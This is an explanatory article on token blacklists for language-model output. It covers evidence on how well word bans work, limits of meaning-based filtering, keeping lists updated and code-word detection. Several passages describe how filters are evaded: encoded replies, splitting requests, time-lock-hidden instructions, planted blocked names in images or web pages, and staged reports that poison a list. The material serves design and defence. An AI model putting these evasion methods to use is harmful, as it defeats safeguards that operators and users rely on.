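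The two bans may also have worked differently. The ban in the GPT-2 test would have missed most mid-sentence uses if the researchers left out the forms with a leading space. Ko and colleagues say only that they set the probability of the banned words to zero. A rule that blocked parts of words more broadly would remove more swearing and help explain the high perplexity.

SASA may also have made the ban more effective. When a ban blocks one insult, the next most likely word may be another insult, which SASA makes less likely. This benefit should be small at β = 10, because SASA had little effect at that setting without the ban.

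To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same ban, without SASA, on both sets of prompts. For now, the 2020 result is the better guide for toxic text in general, and the 2024 result is better for prompts that invite swearing. Both tests used small models to continue web text, so they provide little evidence about a 2026 chatbot that can refuse a request.

### The scorer looks for the banned words

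Both tests used the Perspective API to measure toxicity, which favors word bans. *RealToxicityPrompts* warns that automatic detectors rely too heavily on swearwords, slurs and other "bad" words, which are the words on the list. If a ban changes "You'll regret this, you bastard" to "You'll regret this, my friend", the toxicity score will probably fall even though the threat is the same.

A drop in the score can therefore overstate the drop in harm. This makes the GPT-2 result more discouraging, because the ban achieved little even on a test that favored it. The large reduction on Llama-2 may also overstate how much harm the ban prevented.

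Across the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, the correlation between Perspective's toxicity scores and the use of words from a common profanity list was 0.43, so most of the variation in scores came from other sources, including hostility expressed in ordinary words and scoring errors. When the researchers rated 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for text from the web.

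These errors can also make a ban look less effective than it is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) compares human and automatic ratings of output from a model with 1.4 billion parameters under several methods of reducing toxicity. At least three people judged each text. Human and automatic scores broadly agreed on which methods worked better. But with strong methods, most of the texts that Perspective still rated very likely toxic were false alarms.

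Many of the false alarms mentioned minority groups. After the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Cutting off every text after 20 tokens caused other false alarms, because a word like "assistant" could be cut to its first three letters. A ban on swearwords doesn't prevent either kind of false alarm, so some of the continuations that counted toward the 0.81 in the GPT-2 test were probably harmless.

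Welbl and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on C4, which already excludes pages with words on the Shutterstock list. The model still had a toxicity probability of 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.44 on others, almost the same as GPT-2's 0.88 and 0.48. They did not test a word ban, and the two models differ in size and design, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a model can produce plenty of toxic text after very little exposure to the listed words.

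To test whether a list reduces harm, an operator should have people compare outputs with and without it, rating threats, insults and hateful claims separately from swearing. Raters won't settle every case because toxicity is partly subjective, and those in the DeepMind study agreed with one another only moderately.

### Whether the meaning survives

The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, from July 2026, tests this more directly because players must convey a meaning without the obvious words. The words on the cards are harmless, but the model had to make its meaning clear, much as it would have to when helping someone who asked for forbidden information.

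Google's Gemma 3 4B happened to follow the rules on 34.0% of the 194 cards when the forbidden words weren't mentioned. It followed them on 91.2% with instructions and 98.5% under the stem ban.

Candussio and colleagues measured how much meaning each description conveyed by giving it to a second model. They counted a success if the first token of the answer was among that model's ten most likely next tokens. The table gives the success rate for descriptions written freely and for those written under the stem ban.

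| Model describing | Gemma guessing, no ban | Gemma guessing, ban | gpt-oss guessing, no ban | gpt-oss guessing, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.7% | 17.5% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 17.5% | 24.2% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 21.6% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The ban removed nearly all the forbidden words but much less of the meaning. The rate fell in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by small amounts. The largest drop, from 24.7% to 17.5%, is a difference of 14 cards and could be partly due to chance. The one increase is hard to interpret because gpt-oss often gave away the answer itself under the ban.

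The models guessed poorly, which limits how much the table can show. Their top guess was almost never right, whereas people who read descriptions written by other people guessed correctly at least 85% of the time. Human guessers did better with descriptions generated under the ban than with those from a model that had only been told the rules, but they were not tested on unrestricted descriptions.

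Sometimes the ban destroyed the meaning. Under one kind of ban, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. Such a failure is a problem in itself in an application that gives factual answers, because the text is fluent but completely wrong.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into more interpretable features. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and pushed the activations away from it. Only 55.7% of the descriptions then followed the rules, and about 45% switched to another language. On this evidence, suppressing a concept inside the model can't easily replace banning its words.

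### Why asking is less reliable

Instead of banning tokens, an operator could tell the model not to use certain words. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied when such instructions fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" ("beans"), told the model not to use that word, and had it answer each prompt 16 times.

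Rana first measured each word's probability without the instruction. The instruction failed in about 5% of answers when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A fitted curve gives the chance of failure as:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

P₀ is the word's probability without the instruction. When P₀ is 0.5, the curve predicts a failure rate of about 17%. The curve describes the average well, but individual questions vary widely around it.

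Telling the model not to use a word sometimes made the word more likely. Rana compared the word's probability with and without the instruction on the 624 questions where the model's most likely answer used the word anyway. The instruction had raised the probability in 27% of these, lowered it noticeably but not enough in 40%, and changed it little in the rest. The probability also rose in 13% of the cases where the model obeyed. Priming the model by naming the word is therefore a risk factor, but it doesn't explain most failures.

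Rana examined the model's 28 layers to find where the instruction lost its effect. The forbidden word became likely only in the last six. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. For words that were very likely to begin with, the last layer's feed-forward part added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the instruction failed and 9.7 when it worked. Attention subtracted only 0.8 when the instruction failed and 1.2 when it worked.

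A hard ban is applied after the model's last layer, so it blocks a word however probable the model has made it. The ban is most useful when that probability is high, because an instruction to avoid the word is then least reliable, but this is also when it distorts the text most.

Rana suggests describing a category, such as "any cities", instead of naming the forbidden word, but did not test this. If naming a word can prime a model to use it, putting a long list of slurs in the model's instructions is risky unless a token ban also blocks them.

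These results come from a small model giving one-word answers without reasoning first, and larger models may do much better. In the Taboo experiment, turning on reasoning raised gpt-oss's success rate at following written rules from 72.2% to 97.4%. That still leaves a 2.6% failure rate, which is too high for a word that must never appear.

### The limits of filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule, such as "contains no slur from this list", concerns the string itself, and software can check it exactly. A semantic rule, such as "gives no instructions for a crime", concerns what the text means or does. Glukhov and colleagues give three arguments that no filter can fully enforce semantic rules.

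The first applies to computer programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no general procedure can determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort every program a model might write into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection, where the same problem remains hard in practice.

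Their second argument is that a filter that sees only the reply can't distinguish an ordinary permitted text from an encoded version of a forbidden one. A harmful reply is still harmful when it is translated into a code that the user can read. If a filter permits some replies and forbids others, one could devise a code that turns certain forbidden replies into permitted ones. The filter would have to forbid everything to be safe against every possible code.

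This proof sets a very high standard. With the right code, a weather report can stand for anything, but most of the harmful information may then be in the code rather than the report. The practical danger is a code that works on any text and that a user explains to the model in advance. The model must apply the code accurately, and Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models could not always do so. More capable models, especially those that can run programs, should be better at this. A filter that checks the request as well as the reply may detect the instructions for the code, but a token blacklist checks only the reply.

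The third argument is that a user can ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and then put them together. Each part is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing to block. This method also works against word bans.

Even if a filter permits only two different replies, the user can treat one as 0 and the other as 1 and recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. This would take a great many requests and a cooperative model, and an operator watching the account would have a good chance of noticing. Splitting a text into parts also requires the user to know how the parts fit together. Anyone can get a model to write the letters of the alphabet, but that provides no new information to someone who doesn't know what to spell.

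Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion using time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that is quick to create but slow to solve. An innocent request has many natural wordings, and the choice among them can carry hidden instructions. If an attacker locks these instructions in a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can recover and follow them, but a filter with less time can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary request.

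There is also a proof that, for any language model, there could be another that takes about as long to run and whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's replies. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model, provided that time-lock puzzles are secure, which is a standard assumption.

These proofs show only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof about requests may behave in a contrived way. In the proof about replies, they can also choose the definition of harm to fit the model. Neither proof measures how often a filter would fail with ordinary users, or even with most hostile ones. The proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that filters are useless.

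Users can get round a token blacklist without the cryptography in these proofs, because the model can replace a banned word with a synonym, a description or a code word. The lipogram and MemFree tests showed that a ban can fail in this way even when nobody is trying to get round it.

### Where exact strings matter

These arguments arguably don't apply to many blacklists, because those lists don't need to control meaning. Glukhov and colleagues use a fixed list of ethnic slurs as their example of a rule that software can check. If the harm comes from a particular string appearing, a hard ban that covers its surface variants prevents that harm. The ban is less effective if another string could do the same damage.

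Blacklists work well against slurs, because much of the injury comes from the word itself. A company that bans a slur from its chatbot prevents a screenshot of the chatbot using it. The model could still express contempt in polite language, which is a larger problem that other safeguards have to address.

Account numbers and passwords also suit a blacklist because they have no synonyms, but a user can still ask for one in an encoded form. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, which limit the data and tools a model can use when handling untrusted input. A model that never receives an account number can't reveal it in any form.

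People's identities are harder to protect. A ban can keep a name out of a reply, but the Taboo results suggest that a good description may still identify the person. Banning the name does little for someone whose job title or home town alone identifies them.

Exact matching can be especially useful when a model's output goes to another program, because software usually ignores a misspelled command, whereas a person can still understand a misspelled insult. Glukhov and colleagues see promise in syntactic rules for protecting the tools and data that a model can reach. If a blacklist bans a certain database command, most near-copies that get past it are harmless because the database won't run them. The operator still has to check whether a different command has the same effect. When the model needs only a few commands, listing the permitted ones and blocking everything else is safer.

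## Static lists, dynamic lists and the update cycle

Operators update a static blacklist rarely and by hand, and a dynamic one on a schedule or whenever someone detects new misuse. A list of the commands a database accepts can stay the same for years because those commands rarely change. But the words people use for drugs, scams and insults change all the time, so a blacklist that was thorough in January may miss many of them by summer. An operator can accept those gaps and keep a static list, or switch to a dynamic one.

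| | Static list | Dynamic list |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Falls as vocabulary changes | Stays higher, but trails the newest words |
| Predictability | The same bans apply every day | The same request may get a different reply next week |
| Auditability | Auditors inspect one document | Auditors need every past version and the reason for each change |
| Cost | Mostly falls before release | Every update needs reviewers and tests |
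| False positives | Remain until someone edits the list | Old ones can go, but each update may add new ones |
| Manipulation | Users can probe the list but not change it | Users may be able to influence what goes on it |

### The case for leaving a list alone

An operator can test a static list on a very large set of prompts before release, and the results still hold a year later if the model and software haven't changed. If a user complains in November about a reply from March, engineers can rerun the request under the same rules. With a dynamic list, they first have to find out which version was active in March. A static list also has no update channel, so a faulty update can't remove a common word from every customer's replies overnight.

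These advantages matter most for entries that stay relevant for a long time, such as well-known slurs and the format of a Social Security number. But even a static list needs some maintenance. Its token IDs belong to one tokenizer, so the operator has to convert and test the list again for each new model. Hostile users can also learn a static list's gaps more easily, because a gap that one person finds and shares stays open for others to use.

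### How quickly coverage falls

A simple calculation, with rates assumed for illustration rather than measured, shows how much updates could help. Suppose a list catches 90% of the vocabulary of misuse when it is compiled, that this vocabulary turns over at a rate λ of 0.05 a week, and that a new word takes L = 2 weeks to reach the list because someone has to notice it, review it and test the entry. A share e^(−λs) of the words in use today was then in use s weeks ago.

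On the day of an update, the list reflects the vocabulary of two weeks earlier. After another t weeks, it covers 0.9 × e^(−λ(L + t)) of the words in use. If updates come every T weeks, the average over the whole interval is:

average coverage = 0.9 × e^(−λL) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Time between updates | Average coverage | Coverage just before the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% | 77% |
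| 4 weeks | 74% | 67% |
| 13 weeks | 60% | 43% |
| 26 weeks | 46% | 22% |
| 52 weeks | 29% | 6% |

The average age of the information in the list matters most. It is L + T/2, where L is the delay before a word reaches the list and T is the time between updates. For half-yearly updates it is 15 weeks, nearly all of it from the wait between updates. For weekly updates it is two and a half weeks, of which two come from the delay. Switching from weekly to daily updates would therefore raise average coverage only from 79% to 81%, while keeping weekly updates and cutting the delay to two days would raise it to 87%. An operator who already updates weekly would gain more from speeding up review than from releasing updates more often.

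The turnover rate is the weakest assumption. If vocabulary changed ten times more slowly, half-yearly updates would give 84% coverage and weekly ones 89%, and the extra work of weekly updates might not be worthwhile. Turnover also probably depends on the list. A ban gives people a reason to switch words, so better coverage could speed up turnover.

Coverage also doesn't measure how much harm a list prevents. If someone tries five words at random against a list with 79% coverage, the list has roughly a two-in-three chance of missing at least one. Updates help more against words the model would use unprompted than against people who keep trying.

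Combining the two designs makes sense because some words change much faster than others. A static core can hold slurs and fixed formats, while a smaller dynamic layer holds code words and new slang. Entries that describe a concept, like DIESEL's, may need fewer updates, though a new code word can be unfamiliar to the embedder too.

### China's keyword rules

China has some of the most detailed public rules on keeping a word list current. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes a "keyword library" of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly. The library covers 17 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from calls for subversion to pornography, and each should have at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, with at least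 100 keywords each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so a provider can distribute the other 7,500 as it likes.

The document requires a provider to have a comprehensive library and update it in a timely manner, but it uses "should" for both the 10,000 entries and the weekly schedule. Under its rules for safety assessments, failing a "should" provision doesn't affect the overall result.

Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025 and has the same figures, now in an appendix of reference methods for safety assessments. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translates such documents, says it is unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow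 the standards as they rush to build new models.

Providers use the keywords to filter training data, check what users type and test samples of the model's output. Neither document calls for editing logits. Under the 2024 version, if a user enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending service to that user. The 2025 version lets the provider choose the number.

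The rule closest to a token blacklist is new in the 2025 standard and covers models that run on a user's own device. It requires a security module on the device that reviews generated text with tools such as a keyword library, and regular updates to the library when the device is online. If a phone stays offline, its list would cover 67% of current vocabulary four weeks after its last update, at the turnover assumed above.

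The keyword test is unreliable if a provider also bans the keywords in output. In the 2024 version, the provider puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the sampled replies must pass a keyword check. A ban would remove the words this check looks for, so the model could pass regardless of what its replies meant. The separate manual check of at least 1,000 other questions, with the same 90% threshold, is therefore much more informative.

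### Copilot's words and ChatGPT's names

Two American lists that became public show how entries accumulate. The first came with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found in 2021 that it used a list of 1,170 words to block some input and output. The list contained slurs and other offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*. Dolan-Gavitt judged that some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

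GitHub stored the words on its list as hashes, which hides offensive words from casual readers but also makes the list harder to check. Anyone who has the hashes can still recover words by running a dictionary through the same hash function and looking for matches.

In an archived GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complain of a similar problem. One works in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary categories in the data. Another suggests getting round the bug by prefixing words with "x_" or inventing code words. The thread doesn't establish that the 1,170-word list was the cause, but it shows that false positives can push harmless users into the same tricks as hostile ones. If a dynamic list is updated on the assumption that such tricks are evidence of misuse, it may ban the workarounds too.

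The second list consisted of people's names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five others, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Hood was a whistleblower, but ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. The name filter may have begun in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about him.

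The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or its test site for developers, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT application and stopped the output on its way to the user. A ban on logits would instead have let the conversation continue, probably with a misspelled or different name.

OpenAI appears to have added several of the entries in response to complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes one man whose name the company apparently blocked because he had asked it to delete his data. The article calls hard-coded names a cheap way to avoid legal threats but "hardly sustainable". By contrast, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. The company lifted that block about a week after Reddit users first asked about it.

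A name is a particularly poor blacklist entry because many people can share it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. A reviewer who asked how many people have the name would probably have rejected the entry.

### Changing restrictions without retraining

A token blacklist is appealing partly because an operator can change it in seconds. The alternatives are slower, even when they don't change the model's weights. *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to restrict a model when the forbidden words change often and the person setting the rules can't change the weights or the logits. For example, a clinic might rent a chatbot through an online platform and want it to avoid the word "fat" with patients who have eating disorders.

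The method adds a short computer-generated string to the end of every prompt. It finds the string with an extended version of GCG, a search algorithm better known for breaking safety training. The search minimizes the sum of three terms, which measure how probable the forbidden tokens are, how far the reply departs from the model's normal answer, and how far the reply's meaning drifts from the prompt. The first term penalizes each piece of an entry separately, so a restriction on "apple pie" also discourages "apple" and "pie" alone.

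The tests used five small models and lists of three, six and nine forbidden terms, such as company names and extreme sports. The prompts were chosen because they would normally draw out those terms, and GPT-4 rated the quality of the replies. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | Replies free of listed terms | Quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 13% | 0.65 |
| Instruction before the prompt | 20% | 0.57 |
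| Instruction after the prompt | 46% | 0.38 |
| Optimized string after the prompt | 57% | 0.40 |

The optimized string did better than written instructions, but more than four in ten replies still contained a forbidden term. Each new list took 7 to 30 minutes to prepare on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Weekly updates would therefore be practical for a handful of words, but the longest list tested had 15 terms, and the results give no evidence that the method could handle thousands.

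Li, Jiang and colleagues also tried setting the probability of each term's first token to zero. This blocks every term whose usual token split is on the list, but on Llama 3.1 with six terms it reduced quality to 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the optimized string and 0.67 with no restriction. The drop is evidence against the first-token rule, though they take it as evidence against editing logits. The last-token rule would block far fewer words, but the paper has no results for it. Some loss of quality is also unavoidable when the right answer to a prompt is the forbidden word.

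An operator who controls the server has little reason to use an optimized string instead of a logit-level ban. The string is mainly useful to customers whose provider offers no logit-bias setting.

### A fixed list against a model that chooses the words

Instead of maintaining a list, a system can have a second model pick out the harmful words in each request. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) includes a small comparison of the two approaches. In that study, 43 researchers carried out project ideas that came from either human experts or an AI model, and some of the resulting papers are reprinted. One of them tests "adaptive semantic masking", in which GPT-4o names up to five categories of harm relevant to a prompt, finds the words that belong to each, and replaces them with a placeholder. The static alternative replaces any of 377 listed terms, such as "keylogger"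 and "money laundering".

Both methods edit the user's request rather than the model's output, so the results bear only indirectly on token blacklists. The static list changed 6.85% of 1,110 harmful prompts, while GPT-4o changed 90.63%. The gap is wide partly because the static list contained many technical terms and stock phrases, such as "bomb-making instructions", that people seldom type word for word. A list drawn from real misuse would presumably catch more.

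GPT-4o had broader coverage but also produced many false positives. It changed only 1 of 100 ordinary questions, but 77 of 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as one for a fitness app that tracks a user's location. The paper has no such figures for the static list, so it can't show which method better balances coverage against false positives.

Changing more prompts didn't always make the replies safer. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate against Vicuna, an older and weaker model, was 33% with no masking, 35% with the static list and 13% with adaptive masking. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 0%, 0% and 10%. The paper's explanation for the increase is that masking removed the words that would have triggered a refusal, but the stronger model could still guess the missing words from context.

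Scoring errors may explain part of that increase. In one example, the masked request was to design a website that "facilitates the [mask] of [mask] [mask]", and the reply was generic advice on building websites. The judging model gave it 10 out of 10 for harmfulness because the original request was about illegal drugs. Even so, the test is a reason not to remove harmful words before a request reaches a safety-trained model, because the model uses those words to recognize what it should refuse. A logit-level ban avoids this problem because it leaves the request intact.

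### An update, step by step

The Chinese standards set a schedule for updating the list but don't describe how to do so safely. The procedure below is inferred from the failures described so far, with sources cited where they are relevant. Suppose that sellers of counterfeit pills have started calling them "marbles".

The cycle begins with a candidate word, which might come from a complaint, a moderator or an automatic detector. It should come with evidence, including several real uses, the number of separate accounts involved, and the word's suspected meaning. ChatGPT's filter blocked the name "David Mayer" because a tool had flagged it by mistake, and a short file of evidence would have made the mistake easier to spot.

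A human reviewer then decides whether the word needs an entry and, if so, what kind. Banning "marbles" outright would also block the word in text about children's games, sculpture and kitchen counters. The reviewer might instead choose a context rule that applies only when the conversation also mentions pills or a pill press, or might decide that the model should refuse the request and that banning a word would not help. Reviewers need to know the language and the community concerned, because otherwise they can mistake ordinary dialect for abuse.

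Next, software converts the entry into tokens for every model the operator runs. It generates the singular, the capitalized forms and the forms with a leading space, and checks how each tokenizer splits them. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), a stress test that blocks tokens a model would otherwise write, suggests that a ban's position within a word matters a great deal. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell to 0.01 when the test masked tokens in the middle of words, even though it did so fairly infrequently. Accuracy was still 0.81 when the test masked tokens much more often but only at the start of words.

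These figures don't predict a blacklist's effect, because a blacklist intervenes far less often than a stress test. But if "marbles" is one token for one model and two for another, blocking it could produce a clean substitute in the first and a broken word in the second. For the second model, the operator might prefer to backtrack to the start of the word.

Before release, a regression test checks whether the new entry damages harmless text. The operator runs a fixed set of ordinary prompts with and without the entry, using the same random draws, so that any difference comes from the ban. The set should contain typical requests, difficult ones (here, questions about games and countertops) and programming tasks. *Decoding-Level Taboo* finds that bans damage code especially badly because a required keyword such as "return" has no synonym. A ban on "kill", for instance, would stop a coding assistant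 from writing the standard Unix command that ends a program.

If 3,000 random ordinary prompts show no harmful change, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A service that sends ten million replies a day could still send nearly 10,000 bad ones daily. The Chinese standards include a comparable test. The provider randomly draws at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. That limit applies to the whole model and would be far too generous for one new entry. Counting refusals would also miss the typical failure of a logit-level ban, which is a wrong or garbled word in an otherwise normal reply.

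The operator can then release the new entry in stages. First, the software calculates what the entry would have banned, without banning it. Next, it applies the entry to perhaps 1% of requests, which is simple because a logits processor handles each request separately. If complaints and error rates stay normal, the operator extends the entry to all requests.

Every entry in the dynamic layer should have an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, when someone reviews it. Slang changes, and a ban on "marbles" that is no longer needed can only do harm. Without an expiry date, emergency entries tend to stay. A reader commenting on the Techdirt article recalled that Google responded to a mislabeling scandal by removing "gorilla" as a category, and that the category was still missing years later because the company had not found a better solution.

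Finally, the operator needs to be able to undo an update within minutes. This requires keeping every earlier version in a form the server can load immediately, and attaching a version number to each reply so that engineers can tell which replies a bad entry affected. Undoing an update is harder when the list is stored in a Bloom filter, because the software has to load or rebuild an entire earlier filter.

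### Banned words disappear from the logs

A system that updates its list from its own output cannot detect whether a hard ban is still needed. The ban keeps the word out of replies, so the word's count in recent replies is zero whether the ban is preventing hundreds of uses a day or none. If the system drops entries that seem inactive, it will remove a successful one, the word will return, and the system will add it again.

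The solution is to record the probability that the ban removed. No source describes a blacklist that does this, but it follows from the sampling formulas given earlier. At each step, the software already has the probability of every token before the ban. It adds up the probabilities of the banned tokens to get r, the removed probability. For a reply of n tokens, it then calculates:

h = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

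If a banned word had a probability of 0.6 at one point in a reply and 0.5 at another, h is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The average of h over many replies estimates how often the model would have used a listed word without the ban. With plain sampling and token-by-token masking, this estimate has no systematic error. In the two-token example where the blacklist contains AA, half of the replies are AB, with an h of 1/2, and the rest have an h of 0. The average is 1/4, which is how often the unrestricted model writes AA. A top-p cut after the ban makes the estimate only approximate.

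Suppose two entries each appear zero times in 100,000 replies. If the values of h add up to 900 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the first has prevented about 900 replies from containing the word, and the second is a candidate for expiry. With backtracking, the software can instead count the banned strings it deletes.

A high total doesn't show whether the ban is doing good. The nurse's question about fentanyl and the request about counterfeit pills would both produce an h of at least 0.9. The software can store the numbers without the text, but someone still has to read a sample of the conversations to tell such cases apart, which raises privacy concerns. The log also can't show which words the model used instead.

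### Getting a harmless word banned

If misuse reports feed the list, people can file false reports or stage misuse to add words to it. No documented case of such an attack on a token blacklist has come up, so this risk too is inferred. The danger is greatest when software picks the words by comparing a small set of flagged conversations with a large set of ordinary ones.

For example, suppose "insulin" appears in 10 of 100,000 ordinary conversations, or 0.01%, and the system has flagged 1,000 conversations for abuse. A group that wants the word banned stages 50 abusive conversations that mention it. The word then appears in at least 50 of 1,050 flagged conversations, or 4.8%, which is about 480 times its normal rate. Any rule that selects words unusually common in abuse would put "insulin" near the top of its list, and the ban would keep the model from using the word in answers to diabetics,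 who need it.

Counting accounts instead of messages makes this attack harder, especially if new accounts carry little weight. A daily cap on automatic additions limits the damage. The regression test should catch "insulin" if it includes medical questions, and a human reviewer should catch it anyway. An operator under attack may be tempted to skip both steps to respond faster. It would be safer to apply emergency entries immediately only in conversations that other signals have already marked as suspicious.

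Someone with a good lawyer might also use a complaint to get their name blocked and suppress accurate criticism, which would affect everyone else with the same name. A reviewer can check whether the complaint concerns a false statement, which better information could correct, or any mention of the person.

An attacker can also exploit an entry that is already on the list. Ars Technica reports that Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" into an image in barely legible type. ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, and a user might not have known why. A website owner could similarly add a blocked name to a page's text to stop ChatGPT from reading the page.

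These attacks worked because one name ended the conversation. A logit-level ban would change only the name, so an attacker would have less to gain. A server that backtracks could still waste time if a page prompted the model to repeat a banned phrase. Keeping the list secret offers little protection, since users found most of ChatGPT's blocked names within days by trying them.

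## Finding new words and code words

Updating a blacklist starts with finding candidate words, and software can search far more text for them than moderators can read. The simplest algorithms only count words. They are good at finding new words, such as an invented name for a drug, but often miss ordinary words that have picked up a second meaning. Finding those requires a model that also uses the rest of the sentence, and operators usually shouldn't ban them outright.

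### Words that are unusually common in flagged text

The most direct method compares a word's rate in conversations flagged for misuse with its rate in ordinary ones. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, worked out the statistics for a different purpose, which was to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. The input is two sets of word counts. If a word appears a times in A flagged words and b times in B ordinary words, the software calculates:

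ratio = ((a + 0.5) / A) / ((b + 0.5) / B)

z = ln(ratio) / √(1/(a + 0.5) + 1/(b + 0.5))

The ratio measures how much more common the word is in flagged text. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio finite when a word never appears in ordinary text. The z-score measures how certain the difference is, as An and colleagues' score does for toxic tokens. Monroe and colleagues use odds instead of rates, which makes almost no difference for a single word.

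Suppose an operator has 100,000 words of flagged text and 1,000,000 words of ordinary text, and "marbles" is again the code word for counterfeit pills.

| Word | Uses in flagged text | Uses in ordinary text | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "marbles" | 40 | 10 | 39 | 10.5 |
| A rare typing error | 2 | 0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| "you" | 3,000 | 20,000 | 1.5 | 21 |

The typing error ranks first by ratio, based on only two uses, while "you" ranks first by z-score, as it did among the toxic tokens. Monroe and colleagues had both problems with speeches about abortion. The ratio ranked oddities such as "bankruptcy" high, and a plain difference in rates did the same for "the" and "to". The z-score moved words about babies and women up the list, but a few function words stayed near the top.

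Two common fixes don't help much. Requiring a minimum number of uses moves words used slightly more often than the minimum to the top of the list. Deleting function words in advance can remove important words, such as "her" in a debate about abortion, though this matters less for a blacklist, which shouldn't include "her" anyway.

Monroe and colleagues prefer to replace the constant 0.5 with an amount proportional to the word's overall frequency. This pulls each word's estimated difference between the two sets toward zero, and it removed "the", "you" and "not" from the 20 most Republican words. In the example above, adding 100,000 imaginary words to each set, in proportion to their overall frequency, lowers the z-score of "you" to about 15 and that of "marbles" to about 9. "You" still comes first because people in the flagged conversations do use it more.

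The solution is again to use z only as a cutoff and rank the words that pass it by ratio. The usual cutoff of 1.96 is too low, because with 50,000 different words in the text, roughly 1,250 would pass by chance, as would the typing error. A cutoff of 4 would let through only one or two by chance, and "marbles" would then rank far above "you".

Even a well-ranked list contains many harmless words, because flagged conversations about drugs also mention doses and pharmacies more often than other conversations do. The method also works less well for code words that have a common everyday meaning. If the code word "ice" appeared 40 times in the flagged text and 200 times in the ordinary text, its ratio would be only 2.

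Text flagged by an automatic scorer can also be a poor sample, because code words help messages escape flagging. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, replaced plain terms with euphemisms in 1,000 random sentences on each of three subjects. The average toxicity score from the Perspective API fell from 0.612 to 0.522 for sexual terms and from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs, but barely changed for weapons.

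### Words that suddenly become common

Comparing two sets of text ignores when people used each word. A word that appeared 40 times may be old slang if those uses were spread over a year, but it probably needs attention now if they all came since Monday. Burst detection finds words whose use has risen suddenly. Kleinberg (2002) developed the standard method in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, originally to organize a large personal email archive.

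The input is a list of times at which a word appeared. The simplest version assumes that the word is always in one of two states, a normal one with a low rate of use and a burst with a high rate. The software looks for the sequence of states with the lowest total cost:

cost = b × ln((1 − p) / p) + Σ (αx − ln α)

Here b is the number of switches between states, and p is the assumed chance of a switch at each use of the word. The sum runs over the gaps between uses, where x is the length of a gap and α is the rate in the state assigned to that gap. The sum is low when the states fit the gaps well, and the penalty for switching keeps the software from labeling every small cluster of uses a burst.

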